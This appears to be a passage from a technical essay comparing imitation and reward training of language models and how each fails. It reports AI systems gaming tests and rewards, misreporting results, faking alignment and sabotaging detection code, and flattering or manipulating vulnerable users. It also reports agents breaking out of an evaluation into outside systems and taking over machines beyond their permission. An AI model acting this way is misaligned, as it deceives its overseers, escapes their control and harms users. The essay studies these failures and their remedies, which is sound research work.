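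Other results favour the model's own text. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks and mixed in some of their own outputs to reduce forgetting. In the hardest case, ordinary SFT lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of 13.93 points. Replaying the model's own outputs with a 1% budget cut this loss to 2.29 points, 46% less than with ordinary replay. This implies a loss of about 4.2 points with ordinary replay, so most of the benefit came from using replay of either kind.

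*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot models that process images and language forgot little when trained with RL on one task after another, but forgot severely when SFT replaced RL. Removing any of the method's other components also brought forgetting back. Cheng and colleagues found that RL can also reduce language models' performance on tasks outside the training.

### Separating the source from the settings

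A decisive experiment would train several copies of one model on the same prompts and vary the source of the answers independently of the training settings. One copy would learn from another model's correct answers, one from the starting model's own correct answers, and one from new correct answers that it writes itself throughout training. These three would use the SFT loss, and a fourth copy would train with GRPO. Each would get the same number of trial runs over a wide range of learning rates and batch sizes, and the questions used to choose the settings would be separate from those used to report the results.

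The researchers would then compare how much each copy forgets at equal gains on the new task. If on-policy data are the cause, the third and fourth copies should still forget less after the researchers tune every method. If the settings are the cause, all four should forget about equally at their best settings, though the on-policy copies might forget little across a wider range of settings. The second copy would also test the KL explanation, because its answers come from the closest correct policy. If it forgot as little as the third when trained in small steps, fresh answers would be unnecessary for limiting forgetting.

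Measuring each run's KL divergence from the starting model would show whether Joshi's gentler settings reduce forgetting by keeping the model close to where it started. If they do, that would reconcile much of the evidence. The runs would have to include tasks as hard as the bar exam, because well-tuned SFT on easier tasks causes little forgetting to explain.

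## What goes wrong when the reward or the demonstrations are wrong

A model can keep all its old abilities and still learn the wrong behavior if its training signal is faulty. A mistaken demonstration gives the model one specific wrong answer to copy, while a faulty reward reinforces any of the model's own mistakes that score well.

Suppose a coding model makes an honest attempt to fix a bug 99% of the time and passes the tests in a fifth of those attempts. In the remaining 1% it tampers with the tests and always passes. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.208, so the expected push on tampering is 0.01 × (1 − 0.208), or about +0.008, and the push on honest attempts is about −0.008. As training continues, the model comes to tamper most of the time, although nobody demonstrated tampering. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high reward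 in a way its designers did not intend.

Tasks with no honest solution make this worse, because the only answers that training can reinforce are cheats. If one answer in a GRPO group of eight passes by cheating and the seven honest answers fail, the cheating answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest one gets −0.38.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

A reward model fitted to people's choices has errors too, and optimising a language model against it can exploit them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model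 against each proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

They optimised in two ways. One was RL with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which trains nothing and simply keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the optimised policy to the initial one, these formulas fitted the gold score:

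$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how soon the gain runs out, and each method has its own values for both. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at $d=2$, which takes about 150 samples per prompt, and falls back to its starting value at $d=4$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

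Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. If the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true}\mid\text{proxy}]=\text{proxy}\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the proxy's errors were simple noise with the same variance as the true score, the true score would rise half as fast as the proxy score, but it would never fall. The observed fall means that the errors are not simple noise of this kind. Optimisation may be reaching unusual answers that the proxy systematically overrates.

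More preference data helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, much like ending training early, but did not raise the gold score at a given distance from that point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) updated the experiment with a 70-billion-weight gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. Its formula, which also includes the amount of preference data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation. In both studies the "true" score came from another language model, so the curves don't show the effect of any fault that the gold model shares with its proxies, such as a bias toward long answers.

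Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods like DPO, and Gao's RL formula fitted their win rates well. Correcting for length didn't fix it and may have made it worse. Best-of-n sampling over-optimises too, so the cause is strong selection on an imperfect score, whichever algorithm is used.

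### Cheating that spreads

Rewards from unit tests don't rely on a model fitted to people's opinions, but the tests can have flaws that let a language model pass without solving the task. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it exploits such flaws.

Anthropic researchers started with a pretrained model and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in the prompt or through further training on synthetic documents. One cheat ends the test program early with a signal that means success. The researchers then trained the model with RL on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because these cheats worked there. The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same time its scores worsened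 on tests of unrelated misbehaviour that the training had never rewarded.

When the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked simple questions about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

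Three remedies worked. Preventing the cheating prevented the wider misbehaviour, and so did safety training on more varied prompts. The third, inoculation prompting, adds a line to the training prompt saying that cheating is acceptable in this setting. With this line, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

The inoculation result is the most informative for the dispute over signals because only the framing changed, while the tests, the reward and the cheating stayed the same. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends partly on what the rewarded action means in context, and that meaning probably comes from pretraining on human text. A model trained on text about people who cheat and sabotage may associate cheating against instructions with a generally untrustworthy character.

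The study does not show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and chose environments where the cheats worked. But developers' environments also contain exploitable flaws, and models find them without such help.

### Cheating by the models of 2026

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested on its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

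The cheating was common enough to make METR's estimate of the model's time horizon unreliable. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
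| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It attributes the cheating rate partly to the model's own tendencies and notes that the prompts and task wording can also affect it. It does not say that RL caused the cheating.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI describes similar behaviour during earlier RL training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

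OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that cheating rose over the runs that contributed to the incident, and that probing of systems outside the task also rose during one of them. Some of the training tasks in those runs could not be done as intended. For example, one agent had to set the time on a post through an interface with no such function, so it took control of the machine and earned a reward for it. The report adds that developers often want agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to draw the line between acceptable shortcuts and cheating in training.

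A shorter account published the same day, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is more cautious and says that this reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's use of similar techniques in the evaluation. OpenAI also blames the agents' persistence, the influence of messages from other agents and the difficulty of the tasks. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Using the software and system prompt from OpenAI's public products could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

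OpenAI's evidence that RL reinforced cheating is good, because it comes from the training runs. It doesn't show how much RL contributed to the July attack, since OpenAI reports no comparison with a similar model trained without those rewards. No outsider has confirmed OpenAI's account of training. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the attack, but their investigation didn't cover the earlier incidents in training.

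METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents worked out within hours how to generate the correct answer code for any task. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a code they had obtained improperly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the codes were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

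### What a copy picks up from its examples

A model trained by imitation has no score to exploit, but it can copy the wrong features of a demonstration. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the trained models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge and other abilities, training closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT unless the data closely covered the tested task. Thinking Machines likewise notes that a student model may learn its teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy.

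The SFT loss helps explain this. Style appears in every demonstration, so the model learns it from each one, while a particular fact may appear once or never. The result dates from 2023 and involved much weaker models, and SFT on R1's answers has since given models real skill.

Training on bad examples of one narrow task can also make a model misbehave on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class.

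Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the usual repairs may only hide the problem. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked questions unrelated to programming. In half of the tests, they also told the model to format its answer as Python text, which resembled the insecure code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

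| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, ordinary prompt | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Another mixture consisted of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and scored as well as before on a truthfulness test. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour still misbehaved when a prompt contained coding cues. A developer who ran only standard tests would miss this misbehaviour and pass the model.

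Dubiński and colleagues also re-examined the class exercise that had seemed harmless. GPT-4.1, trained on the same data, did misbehave when a question included cues from the training prompts. In SFT, inoculation prompts removed misbehaviour under ordinary prompts, but a prompt similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring it back, even if it had the opposite meaning. This casts some doubt on the remedy in Anthropic's RL study, although Dubiński and colleagues did not test RL. Training on answers sampled from the model itself and adding reasoning to the examples each reduced the hidden misbehaviour without eliminating it, which gives the third view modest support.

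A person could have spotted the insecure code in the examples, but *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues, describes traits that pass through data with no visible connection to them. The researchers prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose owls over 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. When a misaligned model wrote the numbers, the copy trained on them gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations.

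The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let both models begin with weights $\theta_0$, and let a small training step change the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. On whatever prompts the student trains on, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. With a squared-error loss, a gradient step moves the student in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between that direction and the teacher's own change is

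$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

Under this approximation, the student can't move away from the teacher's change, even if the prompts ask only for numbers. The paper proves a more general result. The argument fails when the starting weights differ, because the same change in weights no longer has the same effect on both models.

This matters for methods that distil between versions of one model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5. If an earlier version had learned a bad behaviour in RL, distilling from it might pass that behaviour on, even with prompts on harmless topics. The owl experiment used text the teacher wrote, so it did not test whether this can happen when the student writes the text.

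### Is a teacher's signal "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines claims that the reverse KL used in on-policy distillation is "unhackable", because a low value always means that the student's behaviour is desirable by the teacher's standards. The main limit is that the teacher may be wrong. Suppose the teacher in the prime number example gives the wrong answer A (12) a probability of 0.80 and the two right answers a combined probability of 0.16. A student that matches this teacher perfectly has a reverse KL of zero, but its chance of answering correctly has fallen from 0.45 to 0.16.

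Training a student to minimize reverse KL to a teacher has an advantage over training it with a reward model. A reward model may give its highest score to an answer that no person would want, and RL can keep moving the policy towards that answer. Reverse KL is lowest when the student matches the teacher, so a fully trained student is no worse than its teacher. A student that has only partly matched its teacher may be worse.

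In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) tested what happens as a student learns to match its teacher. They define teacher hacking as training in which the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the truth, which the teacher only approximates. To measure this, they used a T5 model with 3 billion weights, called the oracle, as the truth. In their main experiment, a teacher with 800 million weights and a student with 250 million first learned from 25,000 summaries written by the oracle. The student then learned from the teacher on 200,000 prompts, going through them 50 times.

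When the student trained on a fixed set of the teacher's answers, it at first moved closer to both the teacher and the oracle, but later it moved away from the oracle while still getting closer to the teacher. The researchers measured both distances on prompts held out from training, so the student had not just memorised its examples. Teacher hacking did not occur when either the teacher or the student wrote new answers throughout training.

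Fresh data worked better than fixed data, but it did not have to be on-policy, since new answers from the teacher also worked. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the protection to variety in the data. With the total number of answers held constant, using fewer prompts and more answers per prompt made the hacking worse. Adding two or three answers per prompt to the full set reduced it. They saw no hacking in the first one to three passes through a fixed set, so it poses little risk to a developer who makes only a few passes.

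They also found a warning sign that requires no oracle. With fresh data, the student's distance to the teacher fell in a straight line on a log-log plot against training time. With fixed data, it left that line at about the time hacking began. The models were small and old by current standards. Fresh answers also only keep the student from drifting beyond the teacher's errors and don't correct them.

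Developers also have a reason to reuse data, since it takes less compute. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) studies a version of on-policy distillation that collects the student's answers and the teacher's scores once, then trains on them repeatedly, so the teacher's mistakes persist throughout training. The paper's remedy uses problems the teacher solved to estimate which stored answers the student can learn from, and gives those answers more weight. It improved on the unweighted version by up to 2.7 percentage points in mathematics and coding, and on several tests it matched or beat methods that collect new answers. Discarding every problem the teacher failed to solve would waste good feedback, because some of the teacher's feedback on those problems can still be useful.

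### Which basis is safer?

The main safety argument for imitation is that it keeps a model close to human behaviour, which people can recognise and predict. For example, a model that copies programmers will make the kinds of mistakes programmers make, which reviewers know how to spot. The evidence supports this argument only when the demonstrations are good and new prompts resemble them. The models trained on insecure code behaved far worse than their examples. Reviewers can also miss problems in the training data, because numbers that pass a hidden trait to a model look harmless. Many demonstrations now come from models trained with reward, so a model that imitates them can learn habits that people don't have.

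Critics of imitation learning argue that it trains a model to copy human faults without checking the model's results. The study of models trained to imitate ChatGPT supports them, since raters approved of the models' answers even though accuracy had barely improved.

The main objection to learning from reward is that it selects whatever scores well, including outputs that exploit flaws in the reward. This is the best supported of the safety arguments, with evidence from controlled experiments on learned rewards, unit tests in Anthropic's environments and OpenAI's own training runs. The problem may get worse with more capable models, because they can find flaws that weaker ones would miss. When the verifier is sound, learning from reward still has the advantage of rejecting demonstrators' mistakes.

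*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) partly defends reward. It argues that reward only determines which of an agent's computations training strengthens, so the agent need not want reward or seize control of its source once it can, though people often assume it will. In the policy gradient, reward is a number that multiplies an update to the weights, and the model need not represent that number. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may acquire habits of tidying. It would learn to press its own reward button only if it pressed the button during training and the reward then reinforced the act.

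The inoculation experiment fits Turner's account of the mechanism, because the same rewards for the same cheats produced different characters under different prompts. But the Hugging Face attack shows that this account is only partly reassuring. The agents reasoned at length about how to satisfy a scorer, which is close to the behaviour that people feared, although they were acting on a mistaken idea of the scorer and the attack earned them nothing. Training may have strengthened a habit of working out what will satisfy a grader, which can do serious harm whether or not the model pursues reward for its own sake.

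None of these studies trains the same model both ways on the same faulty task, so they can't show whether misbehaviour spreads more through reward or through imitation. Anthropic's coding environments would allow the comparison. Researchers could train one copy of a base model by RL on the flawed tests, a second by SFT on the first copy's passing answers, including the cheats, and a third by SFT on its own fresh answers that pass the same tests. They would stop training each copy at the same rate of cheating, then test all three for sabotage and deception, with and without cues from training. Similar results would mean that learning to cheat causes the wider misbehaviour, regardless of the training method. If the second copy behaved worse than the third, training on another model's text would be part of the cause.

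## When a deployed model shapes its own training data

A deployed model can change the people who supply its rewards and demonstrations, so even a sound reward or a good set of demonstrations can go wrong after release. People copy a chatbot's phrasing into their own writing, bring it questions they used to take elsewhere, and get used to its manner before they rate its answers. The next model then learns from that writing, those questions and those ratings. This loop affects both imitation and reward, and it is usually much slower than the loops within one answer or task.

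### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer may default, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear once a model with weights $\theta$ is in use. Retraining then follows the rule

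$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a data point $z$. Each new model fits data that the previous one influenced. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back.

Suppose a platform predicts how many minutes people will watch a video, and shows videos with high predictions more prominently. With a prediction of 0, people watch for 1 minute on average, and every predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing. Starting from 0, repeated retraining gives predictions of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and eventually settles at 2. No data from before deployment had an average of 2. The final prediction is accurate because people now watch for 2 minutes, so checking predictions against outcomes would not reveal a problem.

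If every predicted minute added 1.5 minutes instead, the predictions would go 1, 2.5, 4.75 and keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss is smooth and strongly curved. The loss of a large neural network doesn't generally have this curvature, so the theorem is only a guide for language models. Retraining can also cycle between predictions. If drivers avoid any road that an app predicts will be busy, a prediction of heavy traffic clears the road. The retrained app then predicts light traffic, and the road fills up again.

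A stable model may not have the lowest error after deployment. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the event's probability by 0.3 points. The stable prediction is about 64%, because the event then happens about 64% of the time. A prediction of 75% is too high, since the event then happens only 67.5% of the time, but its average squared error is lower because raising the prediction makes the outcome less uncertain.

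This difference matters when choosing between imitation and reward. Repeated SFT treats each dataset as fixed, so any point it converges to is a stable point. If an RL learner's reward arrives after people have reacted to its outputs, the reward also reflects their reaction, so the learner can raise its reward by changing people.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a penalty on large predictions can control even very strong feedback. In the runaway video example, a penalty that divides each new prediction by 3 makes the predictions settle at 0.67 minutes, which matches neither the original 1 minute nor the 2 minutes people now watch. The videos keep their ranking, though, because a video with twice the intrinsic appeal still gets twice the prediction. The result assumes that some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, which is safer to assume about a video's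 quality than about a person's taste in chatbots.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in RL. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the increase in sycophancy, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI doesn't report a version trained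 without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update, although a user trial that counts thumbs-up ratings can't expose a model that has learned to get them. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

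OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with advice people later regret, but satisfaction can also depend on what people have become used to. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). By OpenAI's count, only 0.1% of users still chose the old model each day. The protesters may have preferred a warm model all along, so the protest is only weak evidence that GPT-4o changed their tastes.

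There is better evidence that deployment changed what people ask. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that its tests had not kept up with the change. An agreeable answer does more harm when someone asks for personal advice than when they ask for a recipe.

### Manipulation learned from simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of training over several rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by other language models, collected positive and negative ratings, and trained on them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error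 and disliked hearing about it. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

In one version of the therapy task, only 2% of users rewarded such answers. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and earlier messages, and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. This is hard to notice from the overall approval rate. Suppose ordinary users approve of honest advice 90% of the time, while the vulnerable 2% approve of honest advice 20% of the time and harmful advice 90% of the time. Giving everyone honest advice would earn 88.6% approval, and switching to harmful advice for only the vulnerable users would raise that to 90%, which would look like a slight general improvement.

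The remedies worked only partly. Harm remained in the therapy task even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, though the model did better on standard safety tests. Using another language model to filter out conversations it judged harmful stopped the lying in the booking task, but the trained model began talking users out of booking instead. The original model and the one that targeted 2% of users did not differ on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

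Silver and Sutton expect people to correct bad rewards as they go, while Byrnes expects agents to get round the corrections. In this study, a small model got round a correction without any sign of long-term planning, which favours Byrnes's view. However, the users were all simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behaviour.

Replacing RL with imitation of highly rated answers wouldn't solve the problem, because the ratings are at fault and either method can pass their flaws to the model. Williams and colleagues found similar results in early experiments with a form of expert iteration, which trains the model to copy its own best-rated answers.

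### Copying text that models wrote

Imitation creates a similar loop when text from one model becomes training data for the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the resulting decline "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Rare content disappears first, and later the outputs become narrow and stop resembling the original data.

Sampling alone can cause this. If a phrase appears in one text in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it. If it does, a model that fits the sample exactly gives the phrase a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. Training errors and limits on what a network can represent also contribute.

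The researchers tested this on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, using Wikipedia text. Each generation of the model trained on text generated by the previous one. When the researchers kept none of the original text, performance declined over the generations, and the models produced some text the first model would never have written. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor. The researchers generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which probably made rare content disappear faster.

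In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that developers don't normally throw old data away. They trained models with 9 to 125 million weights on short children's stories, then had each model write a new dataset as large as the first. Each generation predicted the original kind of story less well when the new stories replaced the old ones, but later generations did as well as the first or better when the new stories were added to the old ones. Models still got worse when the synthetic dataset grew at the same rate but left out the original stories, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

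The table shows the approximate growth in error that theory predicts for a simple linear model under each policy, with the error after one round set to 1.

| Training data | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic data | 10 | 100 |
| A growing set of synthetic data, without the original | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data plus all synthetic data so far | At most 1.55 | At most 1.64 |

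Keeping the original data therefore prevents runaway decline in these models, though they can still get somewhat worse. In a test with images of faces, error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses faded from the generated pictures.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts collapse as avoided if error stays bounded, while *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model can meet the first standard but not the second. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that accumulating too much synthetic data leaves a model worse than one trained on real data alone.

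Researchers also disagree about how much human text is enough. Hardt proves that any fixed share of fresh real data in each round eventually brings a model back to the real distribution. With a 10% share, about a third of the initial gap remains after 10 rounds. If developers keep all the data in one growing pool, and 10% of each addition is real, halving the gap can require multiplying the number of rounds by about 1,000. The proof assumes unlimited samples and a perfect fit. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own text would never change, so the theory leaves out the sampling error that starts collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that small fixed shares of real data seem insufficient in practice, that enough human data does work, and that what happens between those extremes is unclear.

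SFT on model-written answers can still work. The collapse experiments trained models on generated text without checking it, whereas distillation from a stronger model and rejection sampling both add information that the student's own text lacks. However, filtering for correctness won't preserve variety or remove habits unrelated to correctness.

OpenAI found a harmless example of reward and imitation combining in this way when it investigated why its recent models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Training had rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contained these words. The words became more common in the model's rollouts, and SFT on those rollouts made them more common still. OpenAI found many uses of them in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with unexpected mentions of raccoons, trolls and pigeons. The rollouts passed from one stage of training to another inside the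 company, so the loop didn't depend on the public web.

### Learning from users at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs this loop deliberately. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it on whether programmers accept the suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is

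$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent unless that chance is above 25%.

Only real programmers can judge whether a suggestion was good, so Cursor has to release each new version to get on-policy data for the next training step. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these changes amount to about 1% more accepted suggestions for the same number of requests, so most of the gain came from withholding bad suggestions.

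In 2026, Cursor applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that a new version can be ready every five hours, after automatic tests for serious declines. They want the data fully or almost fully on-policy, because older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. In a comparison on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

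Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, the model avoided risky edits by asking questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the editing rate falling sharply and changed the reward.

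The developers argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, because real users notice when the work isn't done. This is plausible for code, which has to run, but less so for personal advice, where a manipulated user may be pleased. Frequent updates add to the risk. OpenAI needed about two days of use to recognise the GPT-4o problem, and at Cursor's fastest pace nine more versions could have come out in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before.

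### Safeguards for each method

Some protections work whether a developer trains on text or on ratings, because they preserve a standard that the deployed model can't change. Others protect only one of the two.

| Safeguard | For imitation | For reward |
|---|---|---|
| Data the model hasn't influenced | Keep the original human text and add new human text | Keep verifiers and some ratings from people who don't use the product |
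| Release tests separate from the training signal | Test for lost variety and repeated habits | Test for sycophancy and manipulation, even if users are happy |
| Records of which model produced each item | Limit the share of model-written text | Discard reactions to outdated versions |
| Watermarks and filters for model-written text | Useful, but imperfect | Little help, since a real person's rating may still reflect the model's influence |
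| Raters the model knows nothing about | Matters only if ratings select the examples | Makes it harder to target one person's weaknesses |
| Penalties for broken or avoided actions | No direct use | Closes gaps like those Composer found |

*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) gives theoretical support for data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering, but also identifies cases where these methods fail. Using raters the model doesn't know is also only a partial defence, because the model can still learn tricks that work on people in general.

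A developer could also try to measure the model's influence directly. In the video example, the first three retrained predictions are 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The second change is half the first, so the feedback is 0.5. Subtracting half of the first prediction from the second then recovers the original average of 1. Hardt proves that this method works in general for his basic model, even before retraining has settled. It fails if people's tastes change for other reasons in the meantime.

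Keeping a random group of users on an older model for several months would help separate those causes. The developer could compare what the two groups write, ask and approve of, and use the difference to correct either demonstrations or ratings. The comparison would probably understate the newer model's influence, because people in the group on the older model also read what everyone else writes.
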